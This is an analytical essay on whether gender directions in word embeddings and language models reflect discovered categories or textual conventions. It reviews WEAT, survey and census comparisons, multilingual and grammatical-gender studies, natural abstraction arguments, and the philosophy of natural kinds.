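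Other experiments suggest that agreement between models is common. Directions for truthfulness, for sentiment, and for the difference between an elephant and a dog can be transferred from one company's model to another's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Results were better for more frequent languages, so frequency seems to help here too. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well.

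These experiments don't show whether gender directions agree better across models than directions for age, class, grammatical number or tense. Lee and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker, and Murphy and Brostow study other attributes, while Bolukbasi and colleagues, Tang and Jiang, and Su and colleagues compare models on gender alone.

Cross-model agreement therefore gives little support so far to the claim that gender is special. Theory also gives a reason to expect similarly strong agreement for number and tense, which are frequent in English and affect the surrounding words in regular ways. A fair test would use equally frequent word pairs for each attribute, apply the same alignment maps to all the directions, and compare the resulting cosines with those between copies of one model trained from different random seeds.

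## Comparing the direction with human judgements, languages and societies

Two models trained on English may give "nurse" the same gender score simply because the people who wrote the text share habits. To find out what the score corresponds to, researchers have compared it with survey answers and employment records, and have repeated the measurement on text from other decades and languages. Most of them used static embeddings from the 2010s, which are obsolete but suit this purpose because researchers can train one on the books of a single decade.

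### The association test

After removing gender components, Kresin and colleagues used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan designed to compare embeddings with people. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words. If people sort faster when career words share a key with men's names than with women's names, psychologists infer that they associate careers with men.

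WEAT uses cosines in place of reaction times. With A for the masculine words and B for the feminine ones, a word's association score is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

For two lists of target words, such as career words (X) and family words (Y), the effect size also takes account of how much the scores vary:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

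The null hypothesis is that the two target lists don't differ in their relative similarity to A and B. To test it, researchers pool the target words, divide them into two lists in every possible way, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

Suppose "office" and "salary" score 0.06 and 0.04, and "home" and "wedding" score −0.02 and −0.04. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so the effect size is 1.94, close to the maximum of 2. But there are only six ways to divide four words into a first and a second pair, so the p-value is 1/6, which is not significant. With eight words on each list there are 12,870 ways, so the same pattern would be highly significant.

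Embeddings trained on large corpora consistently reproduced the biases psychologists had found in people, according to the summary in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). For example, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that "brother", "father" and "grandfather" were more closely associated with science words than feminine words were.

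WEAT resembles the psychological test less closely than its name suggests. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures a mixture of implicit and explicit bias. That seems right, since writers express opinions they hold openly as well as associations they don't notice. It is therefore also useful to compare WEAT results with surveys that ask people directly.

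### Ratings of steak, sports and first names

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 things on a scale from 0 (very feminine) to 100 (very masculine). The list covered occupations, foods such as steak, clothing, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names. The respondents also rated each item on scales from working class to upper class and from white to African American. For each scale, the researchers averaged the differences between the word vectors in a handful of pairs, such as man/woman or rich/poor, and projected the 59 words onto the resulting direction.

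| Embedding | Correlation with gender ratings | Correlation with race ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, books from 2000 to 2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60. Gender scores therefore matched people's ratings better than class or race scores did, with the same items and the same method. Most comparisons between models lack this kind of baseline.

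Gender may lead for reasons other than its importance. Respondents disagreed with one another somewhat less about gender than about race and class. The word pairs for gender may also be less ambiguous than those for race, since "black" and "white" are also colours. The correlations are high partly because Kozlowski and colleagues picked words that vary widely on the three scales, and took the first names from lists of those that best predict a person's race for each sex.

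A gender direction can match human ratings closely and still account for little of the variance in an embedding. In the news embedding, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the gender direction accounts for 0.57% of the variance across the whole vocabulary, compared with 0.48% for race and 0.47% for class. Gender's share is above the average of 0.33% over 300 perpendicular directions but far below the 3.65% for the largest principal component.

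Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested many more properties in 52 experiments, each pairing a category with a feature, such as animals with size, sports with danger or first names with gender. About 25 people rated the items in each experiment. The researchers then projected the words onto a line in a GloVe embedding, which for size ran from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge".

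The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47, and 32 of the 52 experiments gave statistically significant results. The correlation was highest for first names rated by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities rated by cost (−0.15). The method worked for gender and danger in every category the researchers tested, but for intelligence in only some.

The 0.94 mainly reflects a sharp division between two groups of names. The list had 20 common men's names, 20 common women's names and 10 unisex ones. A method that put these three groups in the right order and guessed within each group would agree with the raters on about 83% of all pairs. The embedding agreed with them on 87%, so it had only a little information about which women's names people consider more feminine.

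Grand and colleagues also tested whether they needed both ends of each line. When they projected words onto only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. A word's similarity to "large" depends on many things besides size, such as the topics in which the two words occur. Subtracting "small" cancels much of their effect, because "small" occurs in similar contexts. For the same reason, she − he should be a better measure of gender than "she" alone.

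In all these studies the researchers chose the scales, but *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that searches for associations without being told which ones to look for. Using a list of first names and three public embeddings, it found associations with gender, race, religion and age, among others, and crowd workers judged them largely consistent with human stereotypes. However, first names are an unusually good place to find gender associations.

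When an embedding agrees with people's ratings, it reflects their beliefs, which can be wrong. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues found techno towards the white end of the race scale in both the survey and the news embedding, although music historians trace it to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s.

### Employment records and a century of text

Employment statistics allow a comparison that doesn't depend on opinion. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared the gender associations of occupation words in a GloVe embedding with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They ran a similar test on first names that both women and men have. Occupations and names with a larger share of women had more feminine associations.

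Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended this approach to most of the 20th century. They averaged the vectors of a list of feminine words (f) and a list of masculine words (m), and scored each occupation w by its distances to the two averages:

score = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive score means that the occupation is closer to the feminine words. The measure is a close relative of projection, because

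‖w − m‖² − ‖w − f‖² = 2w·(f − m) + ‖m‖² − ‖f‖²

The first term on the right is twice the dot product of w with the gender offset. The other two are the same for every word, so they only move the zero point.

In the news embedding, occupations' scores had a squared correlation of 0.46 with the share of women in each occupation in 2015, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share of women on that scale therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in the scores. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero on average.

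The score followed stereotypes more closely than it followed employment. Garg and colleagues used Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd ratings for the occupations that also had census figures. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, and women's share of the workforce for 41%. In a regression that included both, only the ratings remained statistically significant. Occupations that scored as more feminine than women's share of their workforce would predict also tended to seem more feminine to the raters (a correlation of 0.65).

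A figure of 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 using ratings from the same source and the same news embedding. The two studies used different sets of occupations and different kinds of correlation, but much of the improvement probably comes from averaging several gendered words instead of using only she − he.

Garg and colleagues then used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In every decade, an occupation's score correlated with the share of its workers who were women, and the relationship barely changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women in any decade. The average score across occupations was on the masculine side but moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of these jobs rose.

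The second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because many things rose steadily in the later 20th century and almost any of them would track the average score over nine decades. The first finding, that the same score corresponds to the same share of women in different decades, is harder to explain by coincidence.

Descriptions of women changed too. Four adjectives are among the ten most strongly associated with women in both the 1910 and 1950 embeddings: "charming", "delicate", "placid" and "sweet". The top ten for 1990, which include "maternal", "caring" and "emotional", share only "soft" with the 1950 list. Garg and colleagues correlated the adjectives' scores in different decades and found a marked shift in the 1960s and 1970s, which they connect with the women's movement. For the 1970s and 1990s, the scores also correlated significantly with survey ratings of 230 of the adjectives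 as typical of women or men.

The jobs and adjectives on each side of the gender direction changed over the century, but the contrast between feminine and masculine words was present in every decade. The method partly guarantees this contrast, because the researchers define it with gendered words each time. A fairer test uses words that played no part in the definition. Kozlowski and colleagues trained an embedding on American books from each decade between 1900 and 1999 and used its gender direction to classify popular first names as women's or men's. Accuracy was high in all ten decades.

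### Languages with and without "she"

Comparing languages offers a stronger test, because their speakers write different texts and use different grammar. In 2020 Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan measured how strongly text in 25 languages associates men with careers and women with family, and compared the results with Implicit Association Test scores from around the world. People whose language had a stronger association in its text tended to show a stronger association on the test. The associations were also related to how often a language has separate words for women and men in the same job, such as "waiter" and "waitress".

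*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web pages in 75 languages. It translated the word lists from the English tests and computed WEAT scores for three stereotypes: men with careers and women with family, men with maths and women with the liberal arts, and men with science and women with the arts. It found stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries.

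That result is surprising if one expects text to mirror women's opportunities, but several problems make it uncertain. Spanish and Arabic text comes from many countries with different economies, so neither language can be matched to a single country. Rich countries also tend to have more text online, and an embedding trained on little text has noisier vectors, which can weaken any association, including a stereotype. Translated word lists may fit some languages better than others.

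Both studies start from a division into women and men, so they don't test whether a learner would find one. The strength with which careers, science or family are associated with one gender varies in their results. This agrees with the century of English text, where the positions of occupations changed much more than the separation of women's names from men's.

Finnish and Turkish could show how far the direction depends on pronouns, because each uses one word for both "he" and "she" ("hän" in Finnish, "o" in Turkish). In the earlier made-up table of neighbours, the two large entries of woman − man were −1.39 for "he" and 1.39 for "she". A single pronoun equally common near both words would replace these with one entry of 0. Other words, such as those for "wife", "pregnant" and "beard", would still distinguish women from men, but they are much rarer than pronouns and so have less influence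 on training.

We should therefore expect Turkish and Finnish embeddings to have a gender direction, but a weaker one than English has. If it turned out to be just as long and straight, pronouns couldn't be the main cause of the English one. Comparing Turkish with Finnish is also useful, because neither language has gendered pronouns but their societies are very different. Any difference between the scores of their occupation words could not come from gendered pronouns. The multilingual WEAT scores alone can't show whether the direction is weaker, because they measure the strength of a stereotype, not the length of the offset between words for women and men.

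### Separating grammatical gender

In languages with grammatical gender, the rules of agreement apply to things as well as people. In Spanish, the article "la" accompanies both "mujer" (woman) and "mesa" (table), while "el" accompanies "hombre" (man) and "libro" (book). Training gives words with similar neighbours similar vectors, so the offset mujer − hombre includes this agreement as well as the difference between women and men.

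Suppose a Spanish embedding has two axes, grammatical gender and social gender, with feminine positive on both. "Mesa" ("table") is at (1, 0), "libro" ("book") is at (−1, 0), and "enfermero", the masculine form of "nurse", is at (−1, 0.5). If the direction from "mujer" and "hombre" ("woman" and "man") is (0.6, 0.8), "mesa" scores 0.6, "libro" −0.6 and "enfermero" −0.2. "Mesa" then seems feminine because of its grammatical gender alone, and "enfermero" seems masculine despite the stereotype that nurses are women.

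*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* credits Zhou and colleagues with a way to separate the two in 2019. They estimate a grammatical direction d from inanimate nouns, scale it to length 1, and subtract it from the gender direction g:

g′ = g − (g·d)d

In the example, d is (1, 0), so g′ is (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The table and the book now score 0, and the nurse scores 0.5.

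The June 2026 study takes this method from static embeddings to transformers, using Spanish and French versions of BERT and two multilingual models. It removes d from the words' activations instead of from g. For scores along g, the two procedures are equivalent, because

[w − (w·d)d]·g = w·[g − (g·d)d]

The researchers estimated d from nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language. They measured how far removing d closed the gap between masculine and feminine nouns along a semantic gender direction, defined by words for women and men. They also measured how much of the gap remained within 100 pairs of occupation words such as actor/actriz, which should keep some of the difference. They compared the difference of means with a support vector machine and with linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for the spread within each group.

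| Method of finding the grammatical direction | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

The difference of means is almost bound to score well in the first column, because removing that direction makes the two groups' averages equal, including along the semantic direction. Its score is below 100% presumably because the researchers tested it on nouns they had held back.

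The second column is more informative about gender. About four fifths of the gap between words such as "actor" and "actriz" remained, so most of it seems to be something other than the grammatical gender difference between the words for "table" and "book". Some of the paper's formulas compute the gaps along the removed direction, where every gap would be zero, but its definition for nouns uses the semantic direction. The scores make sense only along the semantic direction.

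The advantage of fixed sentence templates over Wikipedia sentences also looks smaller in the detailed results. With the difference of means and unweighted nouns, templates removed more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model. But Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six on the combined score, which also counts the occupation gap.

Inanimate nouns also carry some social gender. Spanish writers often associate "luna" (moon, feminine) with emotion and softness, and "sol" (sun, masculine) with strength. The study also cites an experiment in which language models described nouns with adjectives, and classifiers could predict each noun's grammatical gender from the adjectives alone. A direction based on such nouns may therefore include some of the stereotype that researchers want to keep.

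Evidence on transfer between languages supports treating the grammatical part as a convention. The June 2026 study cites a finding that multilingual models transfer gender information more easily between languages with similar gender categories, and that this similarity matters more than whether the languages are related. French and Spanish both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, so success in both doesn't show how the method would work in German, which also has a neuter, or in a language with many noun classes.

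### Sex characteristics and other genders

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) examines how models relate gender words to bodies rather than to occupations. It tested 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with 60 million to 70 billion parameters. These models are now dated, and the study measured their output probabilities, not directions in their activations.

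The researchers gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is", using five characteristics usually associated with men and five usually associated with women. They compared the probabilities of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term some Indigenous North Americans use). The most probable continuation was always "a man" or "a woman". For the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral, it matched the conventional association in all ten cases.

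Hafner and colleagues scored each model by comparing the log probabilities of conventional combinations, such as testosterone with "a man", against those of all other combinations. Every score was positive, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral. Scores rose with model size (rank correlation 0.89), and the largest model in every family scored higher than the smallest.

This summary reflects both a model's gender associations and the overall probability it gives "genderfluid". "A man" counts as conventional in half of the contexts and unconventional in the other half, so its overall frequency cancels out, and the same is true of "a woman". But "genderfluid" counts as unconventional in all ten. A model can therefore score higher because it gives "genderfluid" a low probability in every context, even if it doesn't associate testosterone with men.

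A second measure avoids this by comparing the same continuation in two contexts:

log P(a woman | estrogen) − log P(a woman | testosterone)

This measure cancels out the overall frequency of "a woman". Models still mostly associated "a woman" with female characteristics and "a man" with male ones, and the association for "a man" was more consistent in larger models. For the other five terms, smaller models leaned slightly towards female characteristics, while larger ones showed no consistent pattern. This is better evidence that models link gender words to two sexes, and that the link is stronger in larger models.

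Hafner and colleagues regard the link as a harmful "folk understanding" that ties gender to anatomy. A model could also learn it because most people with a prostate call themselves men, and a larger model should learn a common pattern better. "Testosterone" is more revealing because women's bodies produce it too, so the sentence is true of nearly everyone. A model that continues it with "a man" is relying on the fact that people mention testosterone mainly in connection with men, although men do have much more of it.

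The study also compared the less common gender terms with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model consistently gave all five terms lower probabilities than the median for these nouns, and Mixtral did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Surprisingly, this means that a sentence such as "The person who is male is windscreen" can be more probable than the same sentence ending in one of the gender terms. But the comparison is rough, because models split some words into several tokens. The probability of such a word is the product of several probabilities, so it tends to be low wherever the word appears.

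Hafner and colleagues also reversed the task and asked which illnesses the models associate with each gender. Compared with "a man", the terms for transgender and nonbinary people generally raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. For "a woman", the result varied between models. A score on a line between "she" and "he" can't represent this association, because the association separates the transgender and nonbinary terms from "a man" without placing them closer to "a woman".

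## Discovered or stipulated: what agreement between models can show

A word2vec embedding trained on news and a GloVe embedding trained on web pages rank occupations by gender similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Several explanations predict this agreement. One is that both models detected a division that exists among people whether or not anyone writes about it, though philosophers disagree about what it would take for such a division to exist.

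### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would make agreement between learners unsurprising. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. In a gearbox, for example, this information is the angles of the gears. It also claims that many kinds of minds and machines will settle on roughly the same summaries of systems, and that these summaries are the concepts people already use.

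The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners will agree on natural abstractions. Models do agree on gender, but their agreement is good evidence that gender is a natural abstraction only if they would be unlikely to agree on it if it weren't one.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the hypothesis. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. For two sets of observations, a latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

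- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, neither set tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent variable from either set alone.

Under these conditions, two learners with different models of the same data can translate the variable from one model to the other.

Suppose that half of a population is female, and that each of 22 bodily features occurs in 80% of women and 20% of men. Suppose the features are also unrelated within each sex. Any two of them then occur together in 34% of the population, compared with 25% if they were unrelated overall. Sex accounts for the entire difference, so mediation holds. A single feature identifies a person's sex only 80% of the time, but a majority vote among 11 features is right about 99% of the time. If we split the 22 features into two sets of 11, either set is nearly enough to identify a person's sex, so redundancy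 almost holds too.

In real bodies, knowing someone's sex doesn't remove the correlation between height and weight, because tall women tend to weigh more than short women, and the same is true of men. A natural latent for human bodies would have to include sex, overall size and much else.

Conventions can meet the same conditions. In French, a reader who cannot see a noun can still tell that it is feminine from "une" before it or "elle" later in the text. Once the reader knows the noun's gender, either word gives little more information about the other. *Natural Latents* shows that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observations are independent given the value of a constraint that ties them together exactly. A rule of grammatical agreement is such a constraint. We can therefore use the mathematics to show that a category will translate between learners of the same data, but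 not whether the data reflect facts about bodies or rules of grammar.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

The blog post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often agree but compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast. But their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different. By analogy, learners agree when they have similar data, goals and designs, and the agreement may disappear if one of these changes.

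The post predicts that aliens would share some concepts with us, such as arithmetic, because they live under the same physics. If they also lived at our scale, they would probably have concepts of solid objects and containers. They would need to study Earth, or learn from human data, to acquire the concepts of apples, money and promises. The concept of sex seems to belong with apples, since aliens who studied Earth's animals would notice that many species have two reproductive types. The English habit of calling ships "she" is a convention, like money.

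Agreement on ordinary cases can also hide a difference. The post describes image classifiers that correctly label a picture of an apple but confidently call it a toaster after a change that people barely notice. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions were much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them made sense to people, such as a dark outline that turned a cloud into a mountain. So the human-like concept depended on a detail of the classifier's design.

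Most comparisons of gender between models use familiar occupations and places, on which we would expect agreement. Two models could rank every common job alike and still rank a drag performer, a ship or a robot differently. Checking such cases would show whether the models share a category or only its typical examples.

In the comments on the post, a defender of natural abstractions replied that models only need to share nearly universal pressures, such as those to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. The defender added that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if agreement required more than that. This is a fair statement of what the hypothesis needs, but the evidence on gender doesn't show that these pressures are enough, because Word2vec, GloVe and BERT were also all trained on text written by people.

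In another exchange in the comments, one reader objected that whether things form a cluster depends on the coordinates. Colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. The defender answered that information theory doesn't depend on coordinates. If two sources produce a set of points and we then bend the space smoothly, the clusters may no longer be visible, but we can still recover the fact that there were two sources. For gender, this means that a natural abstraction doesn't require a straight direction. A curved contrast could carry the same information, so the straightness is evidence about text statistics and training rather than about the world.

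*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes agreement almost entirely to similarities between the learners. Murphy and Brostow's results are some evidence against this, because image classifiers that had never seen text partly agreed with language models. But the classifiers still depended on human choices, since people took the photographs and chose the categories.

Human choices also affect which agreements researchers find, because they search for directions they can already name. They look for gender using lists of gendered words, and would probably overlook a direction that many models share but that has no name in English.

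### Algorithms, human minds and conditions on Earth

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that representations learned from text, images, sound and brain recordings share a common structure. They accept the evidence but reject the conclusion that this structure is the fundamental structure of reality. Their simplest counterexample is that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same position in their embeddings, near the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons do not exist.

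"Mermaid" would make the same point about gender. Embeddings could all represent mermaids as feminine without this being a discovery about mermaids. The example shows that agreement about a word isn't enough to establish that the word refers to something. It doesn't show that shared structure is unrelated to the world, because people assembled both creatures from parts of real ones.

Ramidi and Scharp also distinguish the claim that shared structure is accurate from the claim that it is fundamental, and argue only against the second. Accuracy is what matters for gender, because the division between women and men can be a discovery without being part of the laws of physics.

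They list three sources of shared structure that could be mistaken for a universal pattern of meaning. One is the embedding algorithm, which they compare to a program that compresses texts, pictures and spreadsheets into ZIP files, all with the same format. Skip-gram, for example, always builds its geometry from dot products that approximate a table of co-occurrences. The algorithm can explain why gender directions are straight in different models, but not why "nurse" is at the feminine end and "plumber" at the masculine end across models. That placement has to come from the data or from the researcher's word lists.

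The second source is the human mind. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, usually from human eye level, and microphones record the range that people can hear. Even photographs without captions therefore reflect human habits. A model trained on them might separate women from men by hair and clothes, which people choose partly to display the difference. That separation would be a discovery about social gender but only weak evidence about sex.

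One study in the review compared brain signals from people looking at pictures of 92 objects with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, and found similar patterns. Some of the structure that people share must therefore be older than language. But macaques are also primates, so the result doesn't rule out that primate brains organise everything in their own way.

The last source is Earth itself, with its particular gravity, light and ecosystems. Ramidi and Scharp point out that an alien intelligence from a different environment might have representations that don't align with ours at all. This is a good objection to calling shared structure universal, but it matters less for sex, because a category can be real even if it is local. Some fungi have thousands of mating types, and nobody concludes from this that the difference between hens and roosters is a convention.

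Their own explanation is that people experience certain things together and so mention them together, and models learn the resulting patterns. If that is right, "the world" and "shared text" are often stages of one process rather than competing explanations. To separate them, we have to ask whether the pattern would survive if people had the same experiences but followed different writing conventions.

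### Pronouns and gametes

Biologists define the sexes by their gametes, or sex cells. In most animals and plants, females produce large gametes and males produce small ones, a difference called anisogamy. A direction that controls a model's use of "she" and "he" might be unrelated to this definition.

The objection came up in an online debate about sparse autoencoders. A sceptic argued that the features they find correspond to properties of text, not of the world. When another participant gave the example of a gender feature whose removal changes the probabilities of pronouns, the sceptic asked whether the model would also lose its ability to talk about anisogamy. The other participant replied that the feature came from Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, and that one wouldn't expect such a small model to connect the two, though GPT-4 might.

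The sceptic then asked GPT-4o about anisogamy and got a correct explanation of how it relates to the sexes, but still doubted that the concept could be found in the model's weights or activations. A correct explanation shows that the model contains the information, but not whether one feature serves both biology and pronouns or the model learned them separately. The point about size is plausible, since larger models in Hafner and colleagues' study linked gender words to sex characteristics more strongly. But a larger model also has more room to keep separate features for separate uses, so size alone doesn't show whether it uses one feature or several.

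Animal names are a simpler test, because "hen" and "rooster" differ in sex but have little to do with human social roles. Zhang and colleagues included 13 such pairs in their study of static embeddings, where human gender words only weakly predicted the expected gender of their test words. This gives the objection some support. But animal words are rarer than words for people and often have other meanings, as "bull" does in finance, so noise could also explain the weak result. No one seems to have published the same test for activations in a large transformer.

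A test of the gamete concept itself could use an invented species, described in the prompt, so that the model can't rely on memorised facts. The animals that produce the small, mobile gametes might also become pregnant, as male seahorses do, and raise the young. A model that uses the biological definition should call these animals male, while one that relies on associations with motherhood should call them female. Researchers could then remove the direction that controls pronouns for people and see whether the answer changes. As a control, they would need to remove other directions of similar size. They would also need to include questions that can be answered without the words "male" and "female", because a shared feature might only represent those words.

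If removing the direction damaged both abilities, the objection would fail for that model. We still couldn't conclude that the model had discovered sex for itself, because it could have learned about anisogamy from textbooks.

### Kinds, histories and boundaries

Philosophers call a category a "natural kind" when its members have enough in common that studying some of them tells us about the rest. Richard Boyd argued that such a kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, even if no single property defines it. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, because it has most of the other properties and they have the usual causes.

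Sex fits Boyd's account well. Chromosomes, gonads, hormones and anatomy usually occur together because each affects the development of others. Some people have unusual combinations of these traits, but a cluster of traits can have exceptions and still support good predictions. The account doesn't provide a way to classify every exception.

Social gender can also count as a natural kind. Families, schools, laws and fashions cause certain names, clothes, jobs and expectations to occur together, and many philosophers accept that social phenomena can form natural kinds.

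Theodore Bach argued in 2012 that genders are historical kinds. On his view, people are women or men mainly because of how they acquired a social role that earlier generations passed down, rather than because of their present traits. This would explain how the jobs and adjectives associated with women could change so much over the 20th century while the category continued.

Bach's view also changes what we can infer from models' shared ancestry. If two species inherited their teeth from a common ancestor, we learn little about their environment from the resemblance, but it is evidence that they belong to the same lineage. Similarly, if gender is a historical kind, models that agree because their texts come from one cultural tradition may be tracking the kind itself. But they would be learning about that tradition, and a learner without access to it couldn't arrive at the same category.

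Both accounts can be right if Briggs and George are correct that "gender" doesn't refer to any single thing. Sex could be a cluster with biological causes, and gender roles could be a lineage. The direction from "he" to "she" combines them, so there may be no single answer to whether it corresponds to a natural kind.

A separate dispute concerns how much freedom people have in drawing the boundaries of categories. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2014 that categories are tools. His example was an ancient language that classes whales as fish. Speakers who care about what lives in the sea make no mistake about biology by grouping whales with fish. He concluded that people may also consider human welfare when drawing the boundary between women and men, and so accept how transgender people classify themselves.

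Zack M. Davis replied in a series of essays that boundaries aren't free in this way, because we use categories to infer what we haven't observed. Suppose a fleet's records contain 95 fish and 5 whales. If we put them all in one category, we can correctly infer that every animal lives in the sea, but if we infer that each one has gills, we will be wrong in 5% of cases. That error rate is the same whether or not people decide that gills matter to them.

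The two positions are closer than they appear, because Alexander's argument is about choosing a purpose and Davis's is about what follows once someone has chosen the properties to predict. Their disagreement is about which purposes should govern words such as "woman" and how much accuracy is worth giving up for other benefits.

Agreement between language models shows which gender distinction helps with their shared task, predicting words. It can't settle whether that distinction is discovered or stipulated, because the task determines which distinction is useful. For predicting words, it is the one writers follow when they choose between "she" and "he". A model trained to predict hormone levels from medical records might learn a different one.

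The word "natural" can also mislead here. Perfors, Piantadosi and Kidd argue in *Trans-inclusive gender categories are cognitively natural*, using research on word meanings, that categories reflecting transgender people's experiences are more useful and natural than definitions based on sex. By "natural" they mean suited to the way people form and use concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis is about summaries that very different learners would find useful, so evidence for one claim needn't count for or against the other.

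### A binary built into the method

Calado makes a different criticism, based in queer studies. Drawing on Judith Butler and Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, Calado argues that a binary makes its two terms look like symmetrical opposites and seems complete because it leaves out whatever fits neither. Word-vector methods for measuring and removing bias use the same kind of binary.

A gender direction computed from seed pairs can miss distinctions that the embedding contains. Suppose "woman" is at (1, 0), "man" at (−1, 0), "nonbinary" at (0, 2) and "table" at (0, 0). The gender direction from woman − man is (1, 0), so "nonbinary" and "table" both score 0 even though they are at different points in the embedding. Adding a hundred more feminine–masculine pairs with the same offset wouldn't help, because the words in each pair don't differ along the second axis.

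Recent studies still build the gender binary into their measures. *Guilt by Association* (2026) calculates a concept's average cosine similarity with five feminine words and subtracts its average with five masculine words. Positive scores count as female-associated and negative scores as male-associated. Every concept with a stereotyped label fell on the expected side of zero, some by as little as 0.003. The study left its 21 gender-neutral concepts out of this check, and the rule could classify one as neutral only if its score were exactly zero.

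*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) evaluates gender directions by how well they preserve a two-way classification of first names. It compares a classifier given only a name's projection onto the direction with one given the whole vector. This is a sensible way to find the direction that best separates two labels, but a good result can't be evidence that there are only two groups, since the classifier had only two labels. The study states that it doesn't aim to predict real people's identities.

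The supposed symmetry is easier to test. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) built one Chinese gender axis from five seed pairs and another from ten. Both axes had the same five words at the feminine end, including those for "woman", "girl" and "beautiful woman". The masculine end changed much more. With five pairs, it included "luck", "how", "numerical value" and "eldest brother". With ten, words such as "elder brother" and "succeed to the throne" replaced the first three.

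The study's main correlation for Chinese also grew stronger, from −0.111 to −0.193, and the 95% confidence intervals were far apart. The two axes thus match at the feminine end but differ at the opposite end. We would expect this if masculine is closer to a default than to a mirror image of feminine, and it supports Calado's point about symmetry.

The embeddings may still contain a division into two groups despite this criticism. Dev and Phillips found no dominant direction with random word pairs, so the method alone can't produce the whole result. A program that searched first names for associations without preset categories also found gender among them. To find out how many groups there are, though, researchers would have to determine the number from the data, for example by grouping mentions of people without seed words and checking whether two, three or more groups best predict text that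 the model hasn't seen.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

We can put rough numbers on how little an agreement between English-trained models tells us. Let W be the hypothesis that a learner would find the division between women and men in records of people even if no convention marked it. Let T be the hypothesis that the division reaches models only through conventions in text. Suppose W gives a probability of 0.95 that two such models will agree, and T gives 0.90. The likelihood ratio is

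0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds we started with by this ratio. Someone who thought W and T were equally likely should now give W a probability of about 51.4%.

The numbers are invented, and a supporter of natural abstractions could dispute the 0.90. If conventions varied so much that the probability of agreement under T were only 0.50, the ratio would be 1.9. A probability that low might be reasonable for languages with no common history, but it is hard to defend for two collections of English, whose writers use the same pronouns and read many of the same things.

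Adding models doesn't help much either, because their agreements aren't independent. Once two models trained on web pages have agreed, both hypotheses predict that a third will agree too, so the third agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If ten agreements were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 1.7, enough to raise the probability of W from 50% to 63%.

An experiment is more informative when the hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose the probability that a model trained on images without captions will separate women from men is 0.60 under W and 0.05 under T. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability of W from 50% to about 92%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers it from 50% to about 30%. The experiment is worth doing even though the result could well be negative if W is true, because a positive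 result would be very unlikely if T is true.

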